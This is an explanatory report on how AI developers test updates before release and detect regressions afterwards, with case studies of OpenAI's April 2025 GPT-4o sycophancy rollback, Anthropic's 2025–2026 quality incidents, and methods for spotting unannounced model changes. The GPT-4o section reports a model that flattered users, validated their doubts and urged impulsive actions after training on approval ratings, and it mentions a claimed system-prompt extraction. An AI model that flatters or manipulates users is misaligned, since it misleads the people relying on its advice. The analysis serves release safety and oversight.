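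They propose a non-inferiority test, which requires evidence that any loss is smaller than a tolerance set in advance. If even one slice fails, users keep the old version. In the group of 60 photographs, the confidence interval ran from a 20-point loss to no loss. With a tolerance of 3 points, the non-inferiority test would block the update because the loss could be much larger than that, whereas a rule that blocks only updates whose loss clearly exceeds the tolerance would allow it.

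Requiring every slice to pass also removes the need for a Bonferroni correction. A harmful update has to pass on the slice it harms, and a test with a 5 percent error rate lets that happen at most 5 percent of the time, however many other slices there are. Correcting the obvious rule for many tests makes it more permissive, because raising an alarm then takes stronger evidence of a loss. Zhang and colleagues simulated an update with 32 slices and 512 cases in each. One slice lost 2.2 points, and the tolerance was 2. The corrected version of the obvious rule released the update in 99.7 percent of trials, compared with 2.6 percent for the non-inferiority test. Few of those releases would have done serious harm, because the loss exceeded the tolerance by only 0.2 points, but the simulation shows that the obvious rule gives little protection near the limit.

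The company also has to choose its candidate before it sees the certification data. When Zhang and colleagues tested 100 harmful candidates on certification data and released any that passed, they released at least one in 97.5 percent of trials. Dividing the allowed error rate by the number of candidates reduced this to 3 percent. A company can also choose one candidate using separate development data and test it once on the certification data.

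The main drawback is the amount of labelled data the test requires. Zhang and colleagues give a formula for a cautious version that makes very few assumptions about the scores. For ten slices whose accuracy hasn't changed, a tolerance of 3 points and an 80 percent chance of approval, this version requires about 30,000 labelled cases per slice. An approximate test that uses the pairing would need about 1,800 per slice if the versions differed on 12 percent of cases, but its error rate is not guaranteed in the same way.

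In trials on real data, the researchers trained small networks to read handwritten digits, treated each digit as a slice and tried to certify updated versions with 35 to 37 images per digit. With so few images, the cautious test subtracts a safety margin of about 41 points from the measured change. To pass, a new version would have had to improve by about 38 points on every digit, which was impossible because the old one was already about 95 percent accurate. The procedure kept the old version in every run, even when further training had raised average accuracy.

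Certification covers only the slices and scores that the company chose. As with DISCERN, small permitted losses can add up over several releases unless the company compares each new version with a fixed earlier one. Keeping the old version leaves its existing errors in place. If Microsoft had used this rule in 2018 with too few photographs of lighter-skinned men, the rule could have blocked the update that greatly reduced errors for darker-skinned women.

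## Tests before release: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

A release rule can stop an update only if the tests measure what got worse. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, after its usual tests had given good results. Three days after the rollout began, OpenAI started trying to undo the effects because the new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily, a fault researchers call sycophancy. The new version also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which describes the failure and the tests that missed it.

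### From training changes to a release

OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the model's first year. Each began with new post-training. Engineers often test many small training changes separately, then combine them into one candidate model. These tests can show that a change is useful on its own, but not how the changes will act together, so OpenAI also has to test the candidate.

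In offline evaluations, the candidate model responds to fixed sets of prompts on mathematics, coding, conversation, personality and general usefulness. These evaluations find only faults that the prompts provoke and the grading rules cover. Tests of single replies also miss behaviour that builds up over a long conversation, so some of the later tests in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) simulate a user who keeps replying.

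OpenAI's staff also try the candidate in spot checks that the company calls "vibe checks". The testers are experienced model designers who know the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. They can notice a fault that nobody has written a test for. But they see relatively few conversations and rely partly on taste, so they can't measure how common a fault is.

In April 2025, the safety evaluations that could block an OpenAI launch mostly checked whether a malicious user could get harmful help from the model. OpenAI also tested answers about suicide and health, and tested whether its most capable models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. It had some tests for deception and hallucination (invented facts), but used them mainly to track progress. These tests would not necessarily detect that a model praised an ordinary user's bad idea.

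In an A/B test, a small group of users gets the candidate version while others keep the current one. OpenAI compares the two groups' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between paired answers and their patterns of use. This can reveal a change that users dislike, but it is poor at detecting rare harms. Suppose a dangerous answer normally occurs once in 100,000 conversations, and the test covers 200,000 conversations with the candidate. OpenAI would expect two dangerous answers if nothing had changed and four if the update had doubled the risk. Even if the risk had doubled, OpenAI would have a 24 percent chance of seeing two or fewer. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) acknowledges that its A/B measurements of rare responses have wide margins of error.

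After these tests, OpenAI decides whether to release the candidate to everyone. Real use then exposes it to far more people and situations than any test does, but users suffer the consequences of whatever goes wrong.

### The rollout and the rollback

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Its release note described "subtle changes" that made the model more proactive and better at guiding conversations. By Saturday, The Decoder (2025) had reported that Sam Altman praised the model's new personality but admitted that it still "glazes too much", slang for excessive flattery. In *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, Goldman (2025) described asking for feedback on an outline and getting praise such as "amazing" and "absolutely pivotal".

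OpenAI watched early usage and feedback over the weekend and concluded by Sunday 27 April that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which is much quicker than retraining. On Monday it began returning users to the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new problems. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first explanation of the incident.

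### The suspected cause

During post-training, a model writes answers and receives a score for each, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. Willison (2025) was surprised that OpenAI seemed not to have used the ratings this way before, since it had collected them for years. His commentary, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, has the same title as OpenAI's post.

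A thumbs-down often identifies a real fault, but users also tend to reward agreement. OpenAI believes that training on this feedback, combined with other changes, weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The other changes included fresher data and better use of memory, which carries information from earlier conversations into new ones. OpenAI had seen memory increase sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

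A simplified calculation shows how two changes can be harmless separately and harmful together. Let w be the share of the total reward that comes from new signals:

total reward = (1 − w) × primary score + w × score on new signals

Suppose a candid answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.4 on the new ones, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9.

| Share from new signals (w) | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
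|---|---|---|
| 0.2, after either change alone | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| 0.4, after both changes | 0.64 | 0.72 |

Training favours flattery over the candid answer only when both changes are made. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI didn't publish its real weights. It called its explanation an early assessment and reported no experiment that removed the changes one at a time, which could have shown how much each contributed.

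The system prompt may also have contributed to the flattery. Goldman reports that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the prompt before and after OpenAI changed it. The earlier version told the model to "try to match the user's vibe", and the later one to avoid "sycophantic flattery". If the texts are genuine, they show what OpenAI changed, but not how much of the flattery the old wording caused. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) notes that prompts generally affect outputs less than post-training does.

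### Why the update passed

The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, and OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time. But no test in the release process measured it, so the offline evaluations looked good. Researchers at the company were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but their work was not yet part of the process.

The A/B test also looked good, because the users who tried the update seemed to like it. Flattery was common enough to affect a small test, so a larger one might only have made OpenAI more confident that users approved. The test was also a weak check on the new reward, because OpenAI used thumbs ratings as part of both the training and the test, and a model that had learned to win approval would do well in both.

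Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI weighed these vague concerns against two sets of favourable numbers and launched the update. It later called this the wrong decision.

### What OpenAI promised

Besides admitting that its release notes had said too little, OpenAI conceded that it had not announced the update proactively, because it expected the change to be subtle. In its two posts it promised to:

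- let problems with honesty, reliability or personality block a launch, even on qualitative evidence and despite good A/B results;
- give spot checks more weight in the final decision;
- add sycophancy tests to the release process and improve its offline and A/B tests;
- test more thoroughly whether models follow the Model Spec;
- sometimes let volunteers try an update before release, in an "alpha" phase;
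- announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations;
- give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, and let them choose among several default personalities.

### What it did afterwards

OpenAI published sycophancy results for GPT-5 in August 2025. On a fixed set of messages that could provoke flattery, GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the main GPT-5 chat model scored 0.052, where lower is better. In early A/B tests, sycophantic responses fell by 69 percent for free users and 75 percent for paying users. OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training GPT-5. If the test used a similar grader, the model may have learned partly to score well with that grader. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, had warned in Goldman's article that training against flattery might teach a model to avoid only obvious flattery. The A/B result is more convincing because it came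 from real conversations, though OpenAI called it preliminary.

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an outside audit of chatbot behaviour, found that ChatGPT-5 flattered less and disagreed more than ChatGPT-4o in the chat interface, but still averaged nearly one sycophantic behaviour per turn. The audit's October 2025 test of GPT-5 through the API gave the opposite results to another team's August test. GPT-4o's results had barely changed between the two tests, so a difference in method is a less likely explanation. A sycophancy score published at launch may therefore not stay accurate for long.

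*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) compared 102 models from 17 companies by counting the arguments each gave for and against a user's initial leaning. It found no trend toward more sycophancy over time. The comparison used only first responses, so it would miss flattery that develops during a conversation.

OpenAI did not keep publishing sycophancy scores for every update. The GPT-5.1 addendum has none, and the cards for GPT-5.5 Instant and ChatGPT's August 2026 update (OpenAI, *GPT-5.6*, 2026) have no section on sycophancy. OpenAI may still run the tests internally. In October 2025, it added emotional reliance and mental-health emergencies to its standard safety tests. These additions cover some of the harms it had associated with the April update.

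OpenAI only partly kept its promises about communication. In March 2026, it announced a change as small as reducing teaser phrases, such as "You'll never believe", in GPT-5.3 Instant. It also listed known limitations of its June 2025 voice update. But in its six entries on updates to Instant models between October 2025 and May 2026, OpenAI didn't mention any way the answers got worse. The model release notes also have no entry for the June 2026 update of GPT-5.5 Instant, although the August card links to one in the separate ChatGPT notes.

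OpenAI did offer more choice of personality, with ChatGPT presets such as "Professional" and "Candid" by November 2025, according to Axios' *OpenAI says ChatGPT is now smarter, warmer* (2025). The evidence on early testing is less direct. Nearly 200 partners gave feedback before release, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), but that release was a major new model, and selected partners may not resemble ordinary users who volunteer to test a change in tone.

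### Regressions that did not stop a launch

Outsiders can't easily check whether testers' doubts now block launches, because companies rarely announce updates they decided not to release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes new alignment tests that can block a model even from internal use. But OpenAI introduced them because Astra can carry out cyberattacks, so they are little evidence of how the company would handle an overly flattering chatbot.

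The system cards show that a measured regression doesn't automatically stop a release. GPT-5.1 Instant was more conversational than its predecessor, and its score on emotional reliance fell from 0.986 to 0.945, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.1 API with improved coding capabilities and new developer features*. So unacceptable responses on this deliberately difficult test rose from 1.4 to 5.5 percent. Early A/B measurements also suggested a regression, but with low statistical confidence. OpenAI disclosed the regression and launched the model, but the system card addendum gives no threshold that would have blocked the launch.

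For GPT-5.5 Instant, OpenAI used McNemar's test and reported statistically significant losses on gore and sexual content. The score on hateful content also fell, from 0.904 to 0.827. OpenAI described the two versions as comparable in the card because this drop was not statistically significant, but that doesn't rule out a real loss.

The August 2026 update of ChatGPT is harder to judge. In simulated conversations about self-harm, the share of acceptable responses fell from 96.7 percent with the previous version to 90.1 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol, so unacceptable responses tripled. OpenAI released the model after online tests showed no increase in such responses, and promised to investigate why the two results differed. The new model still did better than the May version of GPT-5.5 Instant, which had scored 85.2 percent, and the simulations were much harder than typical use. But because the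 harm is rare, an A/B test that shows no increase is weak evidence that there was none. In April 2025, OpenAI had trusted favourable user data over testers' impressions, whereas this time the evidence against release included a statistically significant decline in one of its own safety tests.

### Should a tester's doubts block a launch?

The April update is a good argument for giving testers a veto because their objections turned out to be right, but the value of a veto also depends on how often testers object to harmless updates. Suppose 10 of every 100 updates have a serious fault, and testers object to 8 of those 10 and to 18 of the 90 sound ones. Of their 26 objections, 8 would be correct, or 31 percent. Blocking on every objection would prevent 8 bad releases and delay 18 good ones, which is worthwhile if a bad release does more than 2.25 times (18 ÷ 8) as much harm as a delay.

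For a product with hundreds of millions of users, some of whom seek advice on personal decisions, a bad release probably does much more harm than a short delay to better coding or a friendlier tone. This may not hold when the update fixes something dangerous. OpenAI reported that its October 2025 update to GPT-5 reduced undesirable responses in sensitive conversations by 65 to 80 percent. Holding it back because it felt wrong to a few testers could have left people in distress with a worse model.

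Testers may also object to a personality simply because it is new, as users did when they protested GPT-4o's removal. If testers could veto a release because its personality was unfamiliar, they would block most changes in tone.

False alarms would do less harm if the block were temporary. When testers say a model feels off, the developer can pause the launch, ask them for examples, and have people compare the old and new versions on similar prompts without knowing which is which. OpenAI later built a sycophancy test from a fixed set of messages, so it could probably have built a rough version before the April launch.

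A sycophancy test also needs cases in which the user deserves praise or reassurance. Without them, a developer could record a change as an improvement even though it made the model withhold deserved validation. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight models on 390 scenarios that invited sycophancy and 110 in which validation was appropriate. A system prompt that told the models to prioritise accuracy reduced sycophancy in all eight, but all eight also withheld deserved validation more often. The rate of withholding rose from 0.9 to 15.5 percent for GPT-6 Astra and from 5.5 to 41.8 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

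## Finding regressions after release: Anthropic's incidents of 2025 and 2026

Tests run before release can't catch a fault that appears later, in the servers or in the application around the model. To find such faults, a developer has to keep testing the live system and pay attention to complaints. Anthropic has published detailed accounts of two periods when Claude's answers got worse, one in August and September 2025 and the other in March and April 2026. Both times, users noticed the decline before the company's own tests detected it.

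### Monitoring a live system

A developer can send the same test questions to the live service every day and compare the scores. The questions should pass through the same router, prompt and servers as users' requests, because a test that bypasses one of these can't detect a fault in it. The developer also needs separate scores for each type of hardware and each group of servers.

Suppose the dog app is right 90 percent of the time, but only 70 percent of the time on one faulty group of servers that handles 2 percent of requests. Overall accuracy falls by 0.4 points. A daily test of 1,000 photographs would miss this drop, because chance typically moves its score by about 0.9 points. If the company instead sends 400 photographs directly to each group of servers, it will measure a gap of about 20 points, with a typical error of less than 3.

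Users find faults that no test covers, but engineers can do little with a complaint that the app "got worse". If the software attaches to each complaint the model version, the app version and the server that produced the answer, engineers can see whether complaints come mostly from one version or server.

The engineers then compare the complaints with the change record, including which users each change reached. A matching date is weak evidence when a company changes its systems constantly. Pingoru's *OpenAI Outage History*, which tracks OpenAI's status page, counts 40 incidents of all kinds in September 2026, so anyone whose answers got worse that month could find an incident close to the date. Engineers can get better evidence by undoing the suspected change for a random half of the traffic and checking whether that half recovers.

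### August and September 2025: three faults in the servers

Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Customers reach the models through Anthropic's own service, Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud's Vertex AI. In *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published on 17 September 2025, Anthropic traced the complaints to three faults in the way it served the models.

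| Fault | Start | Models affected | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error | 5 August | Sonnet 4 | Fix deployed on 4 September, on every platform by 18 September |
| Output corruption | 25 August | Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | 28 August for the Opus models, 2 September for Sonnet 4 |
| Compiler fault in token selection | 25 or 26 August | Haiku 3.5, possibly some Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 |

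The routing error sent some ordinary Sonnet 4 requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for an upcoming context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) of one million tokens. At first the error affected about 0.8 percent of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August Anthropic made a routine change to how it spreads requests across servers (load balancing), which sent many more short requests to the long-context servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the error affected 16 percent of Sonnet 4 requests.

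About 30 percent of the people who used Claude Code during this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. The error rate per message could still be low, because heavy users send many messages. If each message independently had a 0.8 percent chance of being misrouted, someone who sent 45 messages would have about a 30 percent chance of at least one error. The actual errors were clustered, because once a request had gone to the wrong server, follow-up messages tended to go there too. Some users therefore got a long run of bad answers while others saw nothing wrong.

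Misrouting peaked at 0.18 percent of Sonnet 4 requests on Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004 percent on Vertex AI, so customers who requested the same snapshot could have very different experiences depending on where they bought access.

Anthropic didn't explain why the long-context servers handled short requests badly. Kellogg (2025), in *Anthropic full postmortem*, guessed that they ran a differently trained model. If so, one model name would have briefly referred to two sets of weights.

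The output corruption came from a wrong configuration on the TPU servers. A performance optimisation occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. A reply to an English question might contain Thai or Chinese characters, and generated code sometimes contained obvious syntax errors. Anthropic reversed the configuration on 2 September and added a test for unexpected characters to its deployment process.

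### The compiler fault

The third fault was in the step that chooses each token. A model gives every possible next token a probability. The serving software then keeps the most likely ones, usually until their probabilities add up to 99 or 99.9 percent, and picks from those at random. Claude is too large for one chip, so the probabilities are spread over many chips. Sorting them all takes time, so Anthropic used a faster, approximate method to find the most likely tokens. The method was supposed to make mistakes only among very unlikely tokens, where mistakes hardly matter.

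Sometimes the software lost the most likely token instead. Suppose the dog app's model gives "husky" a probability of 90 percent, "malamute" 7 percent and "wolf" 3 percent. If the software loses "husky", it will pick "malamute" 70 percent of the time and "wolf" the other 30 percent, so the user gets a wrong answer even though the model's weights favor the right one.

Anthropic had seen a similar symptom in December 2024, when its TPU servers occasionally dropped the most likely token at a temperature of zero. The model calculated probabilities in a 16-bit format, but the compiler, which translates code into chip instructions, ran some steps in a more precise 32-bit format to save time. Steps that should have identified the same token as the most likely could then identify different ones, which caused the most likely token to disappear. Anthropic added a workaround.

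In August 2025 its engineers rewrote this code to handle the difference in precision and removed the workaround, thinking they no longer needed it. But the workaround had also been hiding the fault in the approximate method. That fault appeared only with certain batch sizes and model configurations. It also depended on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

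Engineers could use the change record to find the August rewrite, and reversing it stopped the errors. But the fault was older, and the rollback alone would have left it in place. Anthropic switched to an exact method of finding the most likely tokens and accepted a small loss of efficiency. It warned that the fix could slightly change which unlikely tokens the software considers, so a few customers might need to adjust their settings.

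### Why the diagnosis took weeks

Sonnet 4 had all three faults at the end of August, while Opus 4.1 had one of them for four days. Users reported different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, and many had no problems. This looked to Anthropic like random variation. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's load-balancing change, because the change was routine.

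Anthropic's usual checks had not caught the decline that users described. Before a wide release, it runs benchmarks and safety tests, has engineers try the model, and deploys to a small "canary" group. The evaluations missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. A model that drops a wrong word into a calculation may still reach the right final answer, and a benchmark that marks only the final answer will count it as correct. Anthropic also admitted that it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations.

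Anthropic's privacy rules slowed the work further by limiting when engineers can read conversations, especially those that users have not submitted as feedback. Engineers therefore couldn't just search recent conversations for bad answers to reproduce. Loosening these rules would speed up debugging but give users less privacy. An automated test for Thai characters in English replies can run without anyone reading the conversation.

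Some engineers thought the company had missed a more basic check. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes Mike Hearn's complaint about an apparent lack of unit tests, which check one small piece of code against a known answer. The criticism is partly fair, since the exact method gives a right answer to test against for any list of probabilities. But a test that runs the code alone can easily miss a fault that depends on batch size and neighbouring operations.

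Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the incident report on its status page, confirmed two of the faults on 9 September, five weeks after the routing error began. It listed the affected models and dates for each fault, so customers could identify which stored answers to check. It also described both faults as resolved, which was premature for the compiler fault. Three days later, after Opus 3 users reported matching symptoms, Anthropic found that this fault had affected their model too. The dates are also slightly uncertain, since the status page has the compiler fault ending on 5 September, a day later than the rollback date in the postmortem.

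### March and April 2026: the same weights, worse coding

In early March 2026 Anthropic began investigating new complaints, this time about Claude Code. It could quickly rule out the weights and the servers because customers who called the same models through the API were unaffected. The causes were three changes to Claude Code, which also affected two related products, the Claude Agent SDK and Claude Cowork.

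| Change | Dates | Models affected | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | Faster answers that users found less intelligent |
| Bug that kept deleting earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tool |
| Length limits in the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 | Worse coding |

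In the first change, Anthropic deliberately lowered the default effort for Opus 4.6 from high to medium. At high effort, the model sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed to have frozen, and Anthropic's tests suggested that medium effort made it slightly less capable but much faster on most tasks. Anthropic explained why it made the change in a message inside the program, and when users complained, it made the setting easier to find. Most people kept the default, so the change caused a regression for them even though Anthropic had disclosed it. Anthropic restored high effort on 7 April.

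The second change was meant to make resuming an old session cheaper and faster. Claude's reasoning normally stays in the conversation so that the model can see at each step why it made its earlier edits. The server also temporarily caches recent conversations so that it doesn't have to process the same text again. The cached copy is gone after an hour without activity, so Anthropic decided to delete the old reasoning once at that point to reduce the amount of text to process.

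Because of a bug, Claude Code kept deleting Claude's earlier reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session, leaving only the latest block. If the user sent a message while Claude was using a tool, Claude lost even the reasoning behind its current step. After the deletions, the text also no longer matched the cache, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

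The bug went unnoticed in human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff. It occurred only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. One of them changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

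Anthropic later ran its automated code reviewer on the faulty change. When given all the relevant code, Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not. The test covered one bug that Anthropic already knew about, and the result would mean more alongside the reviewer's false alarm rate on sound code.

The dates help explain why three separate changes looked like one general but inconsistent decline lasting about seven weeks. The first two were active together from 26 March to 7 April, but users who had set the effort to high would have avoided one, and those who never left a session idle would have avoided the other. None of the three was active from the second fix on 10 April until 16 April, when the new prompt made results worse again for users whose results had recovered. Anthropic also released Opus 4.7 on 16 April, so people who switched to it that day could not tell whether a disappointing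 answer came from the new model or the new prompt.

### Removing prompt lines one at a time

Opus 4.7 tends to write at length, so Anthropic had added a system prompt instruction limiting Claude to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final response, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no regression.

During the investigation, engineers tested the prompt by ablation. They removed individual lines, ran a broader set of evaluations and compared the scores with those for the full prompt to measure what each line contributed. On one evaluation, the length instruction caused a 3 percent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the instruction in the 20 April release.

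Testing many lines on many evaluations will produce some false alarms, and Anthropic did not publish the number of comparisons or the uncertainty in the 3 percent figure. However, the drop appeared in two models, which makes chance a less likely explanation. A company can also withdraw a line of text easily, even if the evidence is incomplete.

The method can also miss a harmful line. If two lines both tell the model to be brief, removing either one leaves the other in place, so neither will seem to matter. Anthropic reported that the length instruction caused harm in combination with other prompt changes, so the measured drop applies to that prompt. The same instruction might do more harm or none in another prompt.

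### OpenAI's search for a fault in Codex

OpenAI faced similar complaints about its coding agent after it launched the GPT-5-Codex model on 15 September 2025. Its usage figures showed no obvious problem. According to *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025), the Codex team spent a week investigating full time.

OpenAI's team first changed the feedback command so that engineers could trace a reported conversation to the exact hardware that had handled it. The team was soon sorting through more than 100 reports a day. OpenAI also moved all its staff to the set-up that customers used and removed more than 60 feature flags, which are switches that turn features on or off for some users. Sixty independent switches allow more than a billion billion combinations, so a version number alone is little help in working out what a particular user was running.

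The team trained statistical models that related the hourly rate at which users kept using Codex to the hardware, software version, operating system, time of day and other features of their requests. Such correlations can be misleading, for instance if older machines happen to serve busier hours, so the team also ran the same evaluations on each type of hardware. Some older machines did slightly worse, and OpenAI stopped using them.

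Other findings were also small. Performance fell as Codex repeatedly compacted a conversation, and more sessions were using compaction than before. A bug in the code that forces output into a required format made the model switch languages mid-answer in fewer than 0.25 percent of sessions. Claude's stray Thai characters had come from a fault in a different part of the system, so the symptom alone would not have identified the cause. The team also found that requests had gained two extra line breaks, which had no effect on performance.

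Some of the change came from users, who were connecting more outside tools to Codex. OpenAI's evaluations suggested that simpler set-ups worked better. This is closer to data drift than to a regression. Tibo and the team concluded that no single large fault explained the complaints.

The investigation missed at least one fault. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, Fitch traced a regression to a security measure that ran before the program's main code, and reported it with benchmarks on 8 January 2026. OpenAI had first shipped the measure on 1 October 2025, in version 0.43.0. OpenAI's evaluations had covered every version from 0.40 onwards, including the faulty one, so their results did not rule out a fault in conditions they failed to reproduce. This fault can't explain the complaints from September, though, because the change was made in October.

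### What users learned, and when

OpenAI's status notices can appear much sooner than a postmortem, but they contain far less information. Pingoru's *Degraded performance in GPT-6.1 Sol Work mode* (2026) reproduces the opening notice from 13 October, two weeks after Wheatley's *OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol delivers Astra-like performance at a dramatically lower price* (2026) reported the model's launch. Within eight minutes of its first message, OpenAI had identified the model and the affected products, which were ChatGPT's Work mode and several versions of Codex. On 27 October, OpenAI opened another investigation into the same model, in three parts of the API (*6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance*, 2026). Neither opening notice gave a cause or distinguished between worse answers, slower answers and errors, so customers could not tell from them whether to check the answers they had received or wait.

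Later updates don't necessarily fill the gap. In May 2026 OpenAI investigated reports that GPT-5.5 was "performing worse for some users". Pingoru's *GPT5.5 Performance Degradation* (2026) shows that OpenAI applied a remedy after about eight hours and closed the incident the next day without naming a cause. But when paid ChatGPT plans had high error rates in February, OpenAI (2026) reported that demand had exceeded capacity for one group of GPT-5.2 servers and that the problem had lasted about 105 minutes. The company may have been more exact about this incident because failed requests are easy to count.

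After the 2025 faults, Anthropic promised evaluations that better distinguish working servers from broken ones, continuous quality tests on the production servers, and faster tools for investigating user feedback. These measures were reasonable responses to server faults but offered little protection against the 2026 changes, because a test that called the model through the API would have bypassed Claude Code and detected no problem.

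The second set of promises therefore concerns the application. More of Anthropic's staff will use the exact public version. The company will evaluate every change to Claude Code's system prompt on each model separately and continue the line-by-line ablations. It will release changes that might make the model less capable gradually, after a trial period and wider tests. Anthropic also reset every subscriber's usage limits on 23 April, the day it published its explanation. In 2025 customers had complained on Hacker News, in a thread also titled *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), that the company had offered them no credit for the degraded service.

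Users objected to the disclosures as well as the faults. In 2026 Anthropic published a full explanation about seven weeks after the first change and almost two weeks after it fixed the reasoning bug. Kellogg appreciated the detail of the 2025 postmortem but called it "the minimum level of transparency". A commenter in the Hacker News thread pointed out that Anthropic had published no error rate for the compiler fault. After the 2026 explanation, InfoQ (2026) quoted a commenter who suspected that Anthropic had deleted old reasoning to save money. Anthropic denied lacking transparency and told Fortune (2026) that it had documented the technical causes in full.

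Some of the delay was unavoidable because Anthropic could not explain a bug before finding it. But it could have told users earlier that it was investigating their reports, and which products and dates those reports concerned. Early notices will sometimes contain errors, as the list of affected models did on 9 September 2025. Anthropic corrected that list in three days, and in the meantime customers who used Haiku 3.5 or Sonnet 4 knew which answers to check.

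## Detecting unannounced changes from outside

When Anthropic investigated its users' complaints, its engineers had change records and could test their own servers. A customer sees only the system's answers, which can vary even when the system stays the same. To detect an unannounced change, the customer has to work out whether today's answers differ from earlier ones by more than chance would explain.

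Statisticians treat detecting an unannounced change as a hypothesis test. The customer sends the same prompts in two periods and starts by assuming that the system hasn't changed, so each possible answer to a prompt is equally likely in both. If a difference at least as large as the one observed between the two sets of answers would be very unlikely under that assumption, the customer concludes that the system has changed.

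A false alarm occurs when the customer concludes that an unchanged system has changed, and a missed change occurs when the customer fails to detect a real one. A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more real changes unless the customer collects more answers, and every answer costs money. A customer who tests a system every hour runs 8,760 tests a year. At the usual 5 percent threshold, they could expect 438 false alarms even if the provider changed nothing. A threshold of 1 in 10,000 would reduce this to about one.

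### From stored predictions to model equality testing

Early work dealt with commercial services that tag images, transcribe speech or classify text. HAPI, a dataset published in 2022, contains predictions from such services between 2020 and 2022, so researchers can compare a service's answers from different years. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports that a related study found significant shifts in a third of the services it tested.

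Language models often word the same answer differently each time, so a tester learns little from comparing one old answer with one new one. Model equality testing, a method from Gao, Liang and Guestrin, compares sets of answers instead. The tester collects many answers from two sources, such as two companies or one company's service in different months, and counts the positions at which each pair of answers differs. If answers from the same source tend to be more alike than answers from different sources, the sources are probably running different systems.

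This takes many fairly long answers, so frequent testing is expensive. Running benchmarks frequently is expensive too. DailyBench, which tested five language models four times a day, stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

### Log probability tracking

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues reduce the cost of detecting changes by using the model's probabilities as well as its words. Suppose an update lowers the probability of one word from 60 to 58 percent. A tester who sees only the chosen words would need more than 9,000 answers from before the update and as many from after it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting this. Some interfaces also return the log probabilities of the most likely tokens, and a tester who has these can detect the drop much sooner.

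The method has five steps:

1. Send a very short prompt, the single letter "x", and request one token in reply, along with the log probabilities of the 5 to 20 likeliest tokens.
2. Repeat the request many times in each period, because batching and differences between chips make the values fluctuate.
3. If a token is missing from one response's list, give it the lowest value on that list, since its true value cannot be higher.
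4. Average each token's log probability within each period, and take the average absolute difference between the periods.
5. Shuffle the responses from both periods into two random groups, calculate the difference again, and repeat this many times.

Suppose three tokens have average log probabilities of −0.5, −1.5 and −3.0 in the first period and −0.7, −1.4 and −3.3 in the second. The difference between the periods is:

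(0.2 + 0.1 + 0.3) ÷ 3 = 0.2

If only 3 of 1,000 shuffles produce a difference of 0.2 or more, the p-value is 0.003, and the tester has good evidence of a change. Step 5 uses the same permutation test as Kübler and colleagues, but on probabilities instead of scores.

To test the method, Chauvin and colleagues made 290 altered versions of five small open models. They trained some versions a little further, deleted some weights in others, and added random noise to the rest. The detection score in this table is the chance that a method rates a randomly chosen comparison with an altered model as more suspicious than one between two samples from the same model. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

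| Method | Requests | Detection score | Cost of hourly monitoring for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log probability tracking | One token in reply to "x" | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Model equality testing | 50-token answers to 25 prompts | 0.670 | $146 |
| Algebra questions from MMLU, a standard benchmark | Short answers to 100 multiple-choice questions | 0.878 | $332 |

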